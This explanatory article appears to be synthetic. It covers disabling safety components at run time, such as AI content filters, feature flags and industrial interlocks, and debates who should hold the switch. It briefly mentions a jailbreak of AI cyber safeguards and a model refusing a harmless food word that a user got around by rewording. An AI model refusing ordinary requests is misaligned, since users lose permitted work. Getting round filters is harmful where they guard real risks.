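# Switching off safety components at run time, and who should hold the switch

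## What a safety off switch is and how it is used

A safety off switch, or safety toggle, is a control that disables a protective part of a system while the rest keeps running. Chemical plants, hospitals and online services use these switches because protective equipment sometimes breaks or gets in the way, and stopping everything for repairs can be costly or even dangerous. But the switch leaves people unprotected if someone uses it carelessly or without authority, or forgets to turn the protection back on.

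Suppose a company runs an AI model behind an input filter, a smaller program that reads each request and blocks the ones that look dangerous. After an update, the filter starts blocking a tenth of legitimate requests. The engineers do not know why, and a corrected filter may take hours or weeks. In the meantime, they can leave the filter on and keep blocking legitimate requests, stop the service, or turn the filter off and keep the service running without it.

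As an invented example, suppose the service handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter still catches 90 of those. The fault then blocks 9,990 legitimate requests a day. Turning the filter off lets all of them through, but it also lets 90 more harmful requests reach the model, or one for every 111 legitimate requests restored. If the harmful requests are mostly for insulting jokes, many teams would turn the filter off. If one of the 90 comes from somebody planning to attack a hospital's network, blocking 9,990 legitimate requests a day may seem justified. People who run, regulate and build such systems disagree about who should make that judgement.

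### Components, toggles and holders

A safety component is a part of a system meant to prevent or limit harm. The filter is one, and so is an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running unless a safety condition holds, such as a guard being closed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the definition in European law with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies either if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The second test includes parts that weren't designed for protection, such as a car's steering controller. AI companies use the term "safety" more loosely in a different way, applying it also to filters that block hate speech or the leak of a home address.

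Safety components around AI models are usually called guardrails. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for controls that intervene while a system is working, by allowing an action, refusing it, delaying it, changing it or passing it to someone else. The paper distinguishes these controls from the goals they serve. That distinction is useful here because only the controls can be switched off, such as an approval step meant to secure accountability.

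The toggle can be very simple. In a product from WSO2, which sells software for managing access to AI models, an administrator sets a severity threshold from 0 to 7 for each kind of harmful content, or enters -1 to disable the check. Process engineers use "bypass" for both the act of disabling a safety component and the resulting state. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), covers the practice in industrial plants and lists other names used there, including "suppression" for alarms and "jumpering" for an electrical connection around a device. The holder of a toggle is the person, organisation or program with authority to operate it.

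Some settings look like safety toggles but don't turn off any safety checks. Users of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can turn off an option named "Switch models when a message is flagged". According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safety checks still run on every request. Turning the option off only means that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead of going to a less capable model.

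### Disabling a safeguard is not shutting down

In writing about AI, "off switch" often means a control that stops the whole system, which removes the danger along with the service. A safety off switch instead bypasses a protection, so the service keeps running without it.

In June 2026 Anthropic did something close to both switching off a model's safeguards and switching off the model itself. On 9 June it released the model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everybody. Fable 5 came back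 on 1 July. Its safeguards were irrelevant during those 19 days because nobody could use the model.

Shutting down, where possible, is usually the safer response to a broken safety component. In *The SIS Just Broke! What Now?*, Roche and Summers discuss safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves, separate from a plant's normal controls, that bring a process to a safe state. They consider putting the equipment into that state the safest response to a detected failure. Operating with a known defect can push the peak risk of a severe accident above the company's own limit. Operators still ask for a bypass because a stopped plant earns nothing and people may urgently need the service it provides.

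### False trips, missed dangers and dead filters

A safety component can make two kinds of error. It can act when there is no danger, which engineers call a false trip and statisticians call a false positive. It can also fail to act when there is danger, which is a false negative. For a filter of a given quality, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, so the people who tune it have to choose a balance between them.

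With Fable 5, Anthropic openly chose to set its classifiers (small AI systems that examine requests and answers) to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and called the extra band a "safety margin". When researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also interrupt routine coding more often. For biology, Anthropic reduced the blocking. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a launch with almost all biology questions blocked, then several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, after which about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. This repair didn't involve an off switch, and it took far too long to be of use when a filter suddenly breaks.

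False trips affect some users much more than others. Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, showed a switching rate of 100% on ProgramBench, one of the tests that outside evaluators were trying to run. The average rate can look tolerable even when a few users with legitimate work get almost nothing done, and those users are the ones who will ask for the off switch.

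Before anyone bypasses a safety component, someone has to establish that it is wrong. If a level sensor shuts the inlet valve while an operator is filling a tank, the sensor may have failed or the tank may be full. Similarly, a jump in blocked requests at an AI service may come from a broken filter or a wave of attacks. These look much alike on a chart, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked requests to tell which it is.

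A component can also stop working altogether, in which case a fail-open system carries on without it and a fail-closed system stops. Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models it hosts is fail-open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered, with an error message attached to the result, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Protection then depends on whether the customer's own software checks for that message. AssemblyAI, a speech-transcription company, had a fail-closed outage on 6 April 2026. Its *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026) records that a configuration change broke the company's content-safety check, and for nearly two hours every transcription job for recorded audio that used the check failed.

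If a safety check fails open, work continues unchecked, which amounts to a bypass that nobody requested. Failing closed avoids that by stopping the work, but customers whose jobs fail then want a way to turn the check off. Sometimes the choice between the two is made by people who don't run the check. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) reports a day and a half of raised error rates in a service that other developers call to screen text. Applications built on the service either carried on without screening or stopped, depending on code their own developers had written months before, perhaps without much thought.

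### The life of a bypass

A deliberate bypass passes through six steps, and each can have a different holder. The table follows the broken filter through them.

| Step | What happens | Who might hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | An engineer reports the false trips and asks to disable one rule | The engineer on duty, or an affected customer |
| Approval | Someone confirms that the filter is at fault and accepts the added risk | A manager, a separate safety team, or the filter's supplier |
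| Activation | The setting changes and requests flow past the rule | Whoever has the password, or a program |
| Compensating measure | Staff read a sample of answers by hand while the rule is off | A moderation team |
| Expiry | The bypass lapses at a set hour unless someone renews it | A timer |
| Restoration | Someone installs a corrected rule, tests it and turns it on | The filter's developers |

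Approval is the step most exposed to pressure. AIChE warns that hurried approvers slip into "seems OK to proceed" thinking, and links such situations to more frequent breakdowns of the safety process. Activation is easier to control by physical or technical means. In the same guidance, AIChE recommends locking the valves that workers use for bypassing, controlling who gets the keys, and protecting programmable devices with passwords. If the person who approves a bypass also has the only password, that person controls both steps, whatever the written procedure requires.

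A compensating measure is a temporary substitute for the missing protection. It has to be big enough to cover the gap, and it has to work, so AIChE wants any substitute device inspected before the bypass begins. In the filter example, three moderators cannot read 100,000 answers a day, so the company might also turn off the model's riskiest functions until the filter is back.

A safety component has been restored when it works again and somebody has checked it. The expiry of a bypass only switches the component back on. For bypasses during plant start-up, AIChE recommends a timer that returns the interlock to full operation after a fixed period, so that nobody has to remember to do it. But if a filter is still faulty when its bypass expires, the false trips return, someone renews the bypass, and after several renewals the approval has probably become a formality.

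### Scope and duration

A toggle also has a scope, meaning how much it disables and for whom. It may cover one rule, one customer or everybody. *Content filtering*, an earlier version of Microsoft's guide, describes a filter that customers set separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and separately again for requests and answers, at three levels of strictness. Two further settings, no filtering and "annotate only", need Microsoft's approval. Under "annotate only", the filter still labels content but blocks none of it, so the operator can see what is getting through.

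Anthropic decides which safeguards to lift based on the customer and the subject. Its cybersecurity partners get the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards in place.

The number of extra harmful requests a bypass lets through scales with both its scope and its duration. In the invented service, a bypass for everyone lets through 90 extra harmful requests per day, or 2,700 if someone forgets to end it for a month. A four-hour bypass for one customer with 2% of the traffic lets through 90 × 0.02 × 4/24, or 0.3 requests. This assumes that harmful requests arrive evenly, which they will not if an attacker learns which customer has the exemption. Still, the first figure is 9,000 times the second, so a rule about "turning off the filter" that treats both cases alike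 will be too strict for the small bypass or too lax for the large one.

### Which AI safeguards have a switch

Whether an AI safeguard can have an off switch depends mostly on where it is applied. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) sorts guardrails by location, from training to the actions of AI agents.

External filters are the clearest case, because they are separate programs wrapped around the model and an operator can replace or disable one without touching the model itself. Monitors, which look for patterns of misuse during or after the event, are just as easy to turn off. Their absence is harder to notice because requests succeed or fail as before, so users see no change. Agents, AI systems that act through other software, have more components of this kind. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi,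 Li and colleagues, 2026) includes permissions for each tool, sandboxes (closed environments that contain what an agent does) and points where a human must approve the next step. All of these are settings outside the model, as are the written instructions an operator gives it at the start of a conversation, although Ramnauth and colleagues note that a prompt can only request a behaviour and cannot guarantee it.

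Refusals that a model learned in training have no such setting. They are spread through its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes related measures that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data or making the model unlearn it. Reversing these measures or trained refusals takes more training or a different model. An operator who runs two versions and can send requests to the less restricted one has something very like a toggle, but most customers can't do this.

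Turning off a service's content filters may not turn off refusals built into the model. *"I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." and incomplete status* (Yoshioka, 2025) describes a developer using Microsoft's service who had turned off every content filter and still got a refusal when the prompt was the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake filled with bean paste. The same word went through when spelled in the other Japanese syllabary. A Microsoft moderator replied that the model's built-in refusal was the likely cause and that the customer's filter settings did not affect it. The suggested remedy was to reword the prompt.

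Most large developers now combine these layers, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Bypassing one filter therefore rarely leaves a model with no protection. How much protection remains depends on whether the other layers would have caught the same requests, which an operator may well not know during an outage.

### Four views on who should hold the switch

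Some argue that the people running the system should hold the switch, because they see the fault first and bear the consequences of every minute of delay. Others would give it to an approver independent of production, since people under pressure to keep a service going are badly placed to judge the risk of running it unprotected. A third view leaves it with the provider of the safeguard, who knows what the component protects against and can vet customers who ask for an exemption. Still others think nobody should have it, because any switch will sooner or later be misused, left off or captured by an attacker.

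## The case for leaving the switch with the people running the system

Large online services employ site reliability engineers to keep the service running and respond when it fails. The case for giving them the switch is that the people on duty usually see a fault first, and that safety components can cause outages as well as prevent them.

Waiting for permission to switch off a broken safety component prolongs the damage. The broken filter in the invented AI service blocks about 416 legitimate requests an hour. If the filter crashed and took down the whole service, the loss would be about 4,160 an hour. If the approver needs an hour to read the evidence, the losses continue for another hour, and for longer if the approver is asleep.

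In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Google reliability engineers Walcer, Guliani and colleagues say every part that a service depends on should have a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverses whatever caused the trouble. When everything is broken, they say, engineers can make an informed decision to skip standard procedures. But they want the risk of a remedy to match the severity of the outage. They learned this in 2016, when YouTube went down worldwide for fifteen minutes and a risky attempt to reduce the load on its servers set off further failures.

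Lorin Hochstein, who writes about system failures, argues in *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that once a system is reliable enough, its protective subsystems become the parts that cause trouble. He thinks they help much more than they hurt, but each one adds complexity, which creates new and confusing ways to fail. Many also sit in the path of every request and change constantly to keep up with attackers, so one bad update can stop everything at once.

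### How a feature flag works

In software, a safety toggle is often a feature flag, a setting that running software reads to decide whether to use a piece of its own code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes the parts. Developers begin by writing a fork into the program. For the invented filter it might look like this:

```
if filter_is_on(request.customer):
    run_filter(request)
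```

Hodgson calls the fork a toggle point and the function that selects the branch (here `filter_is_on`) a toggle router. Every server already has the code for both branches, so switching between them doesn't require a new software release.

The router reads this setting from a stored configuration, which may be a file on the server in a small system. Large systems tend to use a shared store that notifies every server when a value changes. To disable the filter, an engineer opens an administration page and sets the flag to "off", and the store sends out the new value. This can be very fast. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a customer's new security rule reaches 90% of the servers on its network within seconds.

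After that, the program checks the flag on each request and, if the router returns "off", sends the request to the model unfiltered. The router can also take account of who sent the request, so the engineer can disable the filter for one customer and leave it on for everyone else.

Hodgson sorts flags by how long they last and how often the on-or-off decision changes. Release toggles hide unfinished features, usually for a week or two. Experiment toggles divide users into groups so that a team can compare two versions. Permissioning toggles give some users features that others lack, and can last for years. An AI provider's exemption for a vetted customer works much like one. Ops toggles let operators quickly disable or degrade part of a running system, as an engineer might during an outage. Teams remove most ops toggles once they trust the new feature, but keep a few indefinitely as "kill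 switches".

Where possible, Hodgson prefers teams to change flags through the same testing and release process as code. Ops toggles are an exception because operators have to react quickly, and these toggles are faster partly because they skip that process. His kill switches also control things a business can do without, such as a panel of recommended products that a shop can turn off under heavy load without hurting anyone. The same mechanism can disable a content filter, but the people this puts at risk may have had no part in the decision.

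### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A program called Service Control checks that each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, a limit on use. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced Google's full report on the outage on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. The region-by-region rollout caused no incidents, but only because the new code did nothing until a certain kind of policy change arrived. The developers had included a "red-button" to turn the check off, but they had not put the check behind a feature flag, which would have let them enable it gradually, or written code to handle bad data.

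At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready about 25 minutes after the crashes began, and by 40 minutes they had rolled it out everywhere and the smaller regions were starting to recover. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Iowa, one of those regions, took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. GitLab, a platform for software developers and one of the customers affected, had 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

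This outage is good evidence for having a switch. Someone had prepared it before the release, it disabled one faulty check, and recovery began once it was in place. Using the switch also carried little obvious risk, because Google Cloud had run without that check until two weeks earlier.

The timeline is less helpful on who should hold the switch. The engineers knew the cause at ten minutes but did not have the button ready until about 25. An independent approver could have decided in those 15 minutes without adding delay, but reaching them might have been difficult. Google (2025) listed Gmail, Chat and Meet among the affected products. According to the full report, the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the status page. Walcer and colleagues describe a similar problem from 2017, when 350 million users lost their logins and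 Google's teams had expected to manage the outage over the company's own chat and video services.

Google promised afterwards to make Service Control fail open, so that nobody on duty would have to switch it off by hand. That seems sensible for quota checks, but much less so for the authorisation checks that the same program performs.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out malicious traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model needs a file listing the traits it uses, which Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes because bots keep changing their tactics.

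According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The file grew from its usual 60 or so traits to past the software's limit of 200. The program that routes traffic crashed when it read the file, and customers saw the first errors at 11:28. An older version of the program didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away real visitors.

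The engineers first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also happened to go down. The network was unstable because only part of the database had received the change, so the file it produced every five minutes could be good or bad. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services to an earlier version of the traffic software. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. They stopped sending out new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an older file was in place and most traffic was flowing. Everything was back to normal at 17:06.

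Cloudflare's list of remedies included "more global kill switches". If the engineers had been able to turn off Bot Management immediately at 13:37, they would have shortened the roughly three-hour outage by 53 minutes. They might have shortened it further by trying the switch before they knew the cause. Walcer and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to apply a remedy first and look for the cause later, but turning off a bot detector is frightening when an attack may be under way. The staff on duty saw the symptoms within minutes but needed about two hours to be sure of the cause, and an outside approver probably would not have identified it any sooner.

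In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare also admits that during its worst outage since 2019, its own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Before the outage, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a limited set of tools. Cloudflare chose to give more people emergency powers afterwards. By May 2026, it had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and it had rehearsed them with more than 200 people on 7 April.

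### The customers who went around Cloudflare

Cloudflare's customers are also operators. They run their own websites, and Cloudflare was a safety component that had broken and was blocking their visitors. Some wanted to bypass it but couldn't log in to do so, because the login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots, which was also down. Only customers who were already logged in or had an API token, a credential for programs, could get in.

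Other operators did manage to send visitors straight to their own servers, but their sites came back without Cloudflare's filter. This is the main objection to leaving the switch with operators. Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS told Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites had bypassed Cloudflare during a window of about eight hours. He said their developers may have been careless about common attacks because Cloudflare had always stopped them. Criminals watching an online shop could also see from public address records that its protection had gone.

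Eight hours is much longer than the roughly three hours that most traffic was failing. If Turner's estimate is right, some sites probably stayed exposed for hours after Cloudflare was working again, when the bypass no longer helped them. The size of the harm is unknown, because Turner gave no count of break-ins and one company he was working with was still trying to separate attacks from noise after a huge increase in logged traffic.

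Krebs also reports six questions that Nicole Scott, of the security company Replica Cyber, thinks organisations should ask after such an episode. In substance they are:

1. Which protections did staff turn off or go around, and for how long?
2. What emergency changes did they make to the routing of traffic, and who approved them?
3. Did people move their work to personal devices, home networks or unapproved online services?
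4. Did anyone set up new services, connections or supplier accounts as a stopgap?
5. Does anyone plan to undo these changes, or have they become permanent?
6. What is the planned fallback for next time, so that people don't have to improvise?

Operators argue that an improvised bypass calls for better preparation, which handing the switch to somebody else would not provide. Walcer and colleagues advise teams to practise recovery methods beforehand, and compare relying on an untested one to using a ladder for the first time during a fire. They also recommend building reduced modes of service in advance. A shop could keep a second, simpler filter ready as a compensating measure and rehearse switching to it. Martin Greenfield, a consultant quoted by Krebs, recommends spreading such protection across several zones and using more than one supplier for address records.

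Customers could also make some of these decisions before an outage. In the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes a promise that Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, made after a kill switch set off a second, shorter outage on 5 December. Knecht expected some services to let each customer choose whether they fail open or closed. A site owner who chooses in advance can consult a security team without also having to deal with a crashed website.

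Preparation doesn't remove the operator's conflict of interest, though. A shop owner whose site is offline loses sales every minute and can see the loss. If an intruder copies the customer records during the bypass, much of the harm falls on the customers. An operator may judge the technical risk well and still give too little weight to a loss that other people will bear.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

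Operators can also suffer because someone else holds the control. In 2024 CrowdStrike sent two kinds of update to Falcon, its security software that runs on customers' computers, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers could stay one or two releases behind on the program itself, but they could not hold back "Rapid Response Content", small files that specify which suspicious behaviour Falcon should look for.

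CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, and Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the new file, which required Falcon to examine a 21st input value, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier files and tests had used a wildcard for the 21st, which matches any value, so the program had never tried to read it. This time it did, and read past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole operating system.

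CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the machines that had already crashed. By its count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days later. A feature flag inside Falcon would have been little help to the machines' owners, because a computer that crashes as it starts may never read a new setting. The owners needed a way to block the file before it reached their machines.

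CrowdStrike has since given customers control over where and when the content installs. Its *One Year Later* describes separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, and an option to lock content, called pinning. A two-hour delay would have protected critical machines in July 2024, since CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file by then. But the delay would have worked only because other computers installed the file first and crashed. If every customer waited two hours, the fault would hit them all two hours later. CrowdStrike therefore also began releasing content in stages, starting with a small group of machines and continuing only if those stay healthy.

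Of the three outages, the CrowdStrike one gives operators the strongest claim to some control. A hospital knows which of its computers it most needs to keep running, and CrowdStrike doesn't. But CrowdStrike knows what a new file protects against and how urgently customers need it. A customer who pins old content and forgets about it has in effect left part of a safety component switched off, because Falcon stops receiving updates for detecting new attacks.

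### Going back instead of switching off

An AI safety filter caused a similar outage in 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on 27 February disrupted the filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Customers received overload errors from 04:37 to 06:35 Pacific time. An automatic alert reached engineers at 04:54. They restored the earlier configuration and added capacity, which brought the models back with their filter working.

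Engineers ended only one of these four outages by disabling a check, at Google in June 2025. In the others, they restored an older bot file at Cloudflare, withdrew a faulty content file at CrowdStrike, and restored an earlier filter configuration for Gemini. The operators' case is much easier to accept if it covers only changes like these three. An engineer who restores yesterday's filter keeps the protection it gave, so there is little reason to make them wait for permission. The evidence for letting the same engineer run the service with no filter is weaker, because it comes from the companies' own accounts, which do not compare engineers acting alone with engineers who had to ask someone first.

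Cloudflare has since built this order into its software. If a new configuration is unreadable, its systems keep using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If they can't, they fail open or closed, depending on the product. The bot detector now fails open.

Going back to an older version does not always help, because it may have the same fault or a weakness that attackers already know about. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, going back to the old one would have let the technique work again. If a new filter in that situation blocked legitimate work, an engineer would have to choose between restoring the known weakness, stopping the service and running without a filter, while customers complained and the outage continued.

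## The case for approval by someone independent of production

Refineries and chemical plants had to decide who may switch off safety devices long before AI services did. Many process-safety engineers, who work to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, think the people responsible for production should not decide alone to run without protection. A shift team sees the cost of a stopped plant within minutes, but the accident that the protection guards against may not happen during any team member's career. A team that has bypassed the same device twenty times without harm will expect the next bypass to be safe too.

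### What the protection does

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) gives the example of a vessel that an ordinary controller holds at a pressure of 3 bar. If the controller fails and the pressure passes 3.75 bar, a safety instrumented system takes over. A separate sensor signals a safety computer, which closes a shut-off valve. If that doesn't work, a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar, below the 5 bar the vessel can withstand.

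Goteti assumes that the controller fails once every ten years, and that the automatic shut-off and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred when needed. The vessel then explodes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, which just meets the example's limit for an accident that kills one person. With the shut-off bypassed, the rate is a hundred times higher, or once in 1,000 years, and nobody working at the plant could tell the difference from experience.

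Engineers call the one-in-a-hundred figure the function's probability of failure on demand, and they use it to sort functions into safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level requires a probability ten times lower.

### Why plants need bypasses at all

One reason for independent approval is the need for regular testing. A shut-off valve can stand open for years, and without a test nobody finds out that it has jammed until it has to close. The official guidance to the main international standard, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), gives the example of a valve that fails once in 25,000 hours on average, with half of the failures dangerous. The plant tests it weekly, so a hidden fault lasts an average of about 84 hours before a test reveals it, plus 8 hours for the repair. The probability that the valve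 won't work when needed is 92/50,000, or about 0.0018. With a yearly test it would be about 0.088, almost fifty times as high.

Closing a valve to test it may stop the plant, so technicians often bypass part of the system while they test the rest. If each weekly test needed an hour's bypass, the safety function would be off for one hour in 168, or about 0.6% of the time. That is more than three times the probability of a hidden fault, so testing too often can make the function less likely to work when needed.

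Plants also bypass broken instruments that cause false trips. Start-up is a different problem, because some protections are designed for a plant that is already running. In Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*, Luis Garcia of Siemens describes a furnace whose fuel valves close whenever the sensors detect no flame. Someone has to override those sensors to light the burner, since there can be no flame until fuel flows. Garcia says that plants commonly suspend the safety system during start-up and have a team watch closely instead, although start-ups and shutdowns are the most dangerous periods.

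Garcia proposes programming the override in advance. A gas drier, for example, shuts down if it is too cold, as it always is at startup. Under the manual procedure, operators bypass every temperature sensor, raise the flow in steps and remove the bypasses one at a time within ten minutes. With the automatic version, they press one button, and the unit shuts itself down if the temperatures are not right after ten minutes. Siemens sells software for this, which helps explain Garcia's enthusiasm, but a limit built into the safety system is still a stronger safeguard than a written instruction. Programming the bypass in advance also lets people outside production examine it at the design stage, when nobody is waiting for the product.

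### What IEC 61511 requires

The standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the first edition, *Functional safety* (2003), the IEC told designers to minimise the need for bypasses while a plant is running, and to protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords. In the 2016 edition that replaced it, as quoted by the consultancy Kenexis, the IEC gives locks and passwords as examples and calls for their use "in conjunction with effective management controls".

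Other clauses deal with running a plant while a bypass is active. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, quotes them at length. In substance:

- The plant may keep operating only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough.
- Operators must have written procedures for the time before and during the bypass and for its removal, and must know how long it may last.
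- Every bypass needs authorisation, an indication that it is active, and an entry in a log.
- Alarms and the manual shutdown must keep working throughout.

The clause on authorisation does not specify who must give it, so a plant could apparently comply with a signature from the supervisor whose output is at stake. Those who want an approver from outside production are therefore asking for more than the wording requires.

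Equipment can enforce part of the requirement for independent approval. In a common arrangement that Kenexis describes, an operator selects the sensor to bypass on a control-room screen, but the bypass takes effect only if someone has also turned a physical key switch to "enable". Turning the key back removes every bypass, even if the link to the screen has failed. If somebody outside the control room keeps the key, the operator can't act alone. Kenexis warns that without proper control the switch may be left on "enable" far too much of the time. A key on the bypass switch also doesn't stop someone from rewriting the safety controller's program, as intruders tried to do in the 2017 Triton attack.

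### One bypass, from permit to restoration

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes the procedure at a TOTAL refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, using a gasoline tank as an example. A sensor closes the filling valve when the tank is nearly full. Without it, the tank could overflow, and the spilled gasoline could catch fire and kill a worker. Suppose the sensor fails during a delivery.

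Before bypassing a sensor, the operator has to confirm from other readings that it is wrong. A history of trouble with the instrument is not enough. If nobody knows the cause of an upset, the refinery forbids a bypass.

The operator then fills in a form with the instrument, reason, repair order and affected equipment. A database lists the other protections against the same accident and the compensating measures to use. For the tank, staff check that the gasoline is going to the right place and that the whole batch will fit. They compare the rising level with the flow rate and watch the level continuously. If a level instrument raises a fault alarm, they stop filling.

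A shift or process supervisor signs to confirm that these measures are in place. Whoever installs the bypass records where and how they did it. The form stays at the control panel, and each shift tells the next about the bypass. The permit lasts at most 60 hours, or five shifts. After that, a shift supervisor or superintendent must authorise "extended use" for a stated number of hours. When those run out, the refinery must implement a plan that gives equivalent protection, so that it no longer needs the bypass.

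To restore the protection, a technician would replace and test the sensor, and the operator would compare its reading with the other gauge before removing the bypass.

The procedure is careful, but the approvers are not independent of production, because supervisors help run the unit. The form even allows a shift supervisor to have someone else sign on their behalf. The database is probably a better safeguard against pressure at the time of the decision than the approval step is, because experienced operators supplied the measures, and their supervisors checked them, before any delivery was waiting.

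### How much risk a bypass adds

Suppose a safety function fails on demand with average probability P, and the plant runs with it bypassed for a fraction f of the time. While active, the function fails with probability P. While bypassed, it fails every time. The overall probability is

(1 − f) × P + f,

which is close to P + f when both numbers are small. With P = 0.01, a bypass of 87.6 hours a year makes f equal to 0.01 as well, since a year has 8,760 hours, and the total doubles to about 0.02.

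A compensating measure reduces the added part. If the measure fails one time in ten, the bypass adds about 0.001 instead of 0.01. The table gives approximate totals for a function with P = 0.01.

| Hours bypassed in a year | No compensating measure | Measure that fails 1 time in 10 | Measure that fails 1 time in 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
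| 87.6 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| 720 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.051 |

The measure is often a person. Goteti's figures give operators who respond to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1, but for people under stress the probability is between 0.5 and 1. The last column may therefore be more realistic for a difficult start-up. The measure also has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. In Goteti's vessel, an operator watching a pressure alarm would not help if the alarm took its reading from the controller that had failed.

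Functions with stricter reliability targets lose proportionally more protection when they are switched off. If P is 0.001, the same 87.6 hours without a substitute raise the total to about 0.011, eleven times the original figure, which leaves the plant with the protection of a much cheaper system than the one it bought.

Kenexis argues that the repair time or test interval already used in the reliability calculation should set the maximum length of a bypass. The examples in the Indian edition assume that repairs take 8 hours. If a designer made that assumption but the site allowed 60-hour bypasses, the calculated P would no longer apply to the plant.

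The formula is also valid only if danger is equally likely at every hour, which is not true of start-ups. If start-up took 1% of the year but produced 10% of the dangerous moments, bypassing the function throughout start-up would raise the total to about 0.11, because the total depends on the share of dangerous moments that fall within the bypass.

For Goteti's vessel, 87.6 unprotected hours a year would double the expected rate of explosions to one in 50,000 years. A compensating measure that fails one time in ten would lower the rate to one in about 91,000 years, still slightly over the limit. The controller fails only once in ten years, so a failure would coincide with the bypass about once in 1,000 years, and even then the relief valve would usually work. Operators could therefore repeat the bypass every year throughout their careers without seeing a problem. This is a strong reason to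 bring in someone who judges the bypass by calculation rather than by how the last one went.

The invented AI filter differs in both respects. It already misses 10 harmful requests in 100, so P is 0.1, and 87.6 hours of bypass a year would raise the total only to about 0.11. But harmful requests arrive every day, and the bypass would let through about 330 more. While an approver at a chemical plant judges a small chance of disaster, an approver at the AI service can be fairly sure that some harm will get through and has to judge how serious it will be.

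### Bayer CropScience, 28 August 2008

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes an explosion that killed two workers at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. During the start-up that led to it, operators bypassed an interlock, as some of them were used to doing.

The vessel that exploded was a residue treater, which destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by heating it in solvent. Operators were supposed to put in clean solvent first and heat it to about 135°C, so that methomyl would break down as fast as it arrived. Two interlocks kept the feed valve shut, one until the liquid was hot enough and the other until it was circulating.

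Operators told the investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some had got used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature. The heat from the methomyl breaking down made up the difference. This had not caused an explosion when the vessel was properly filled.

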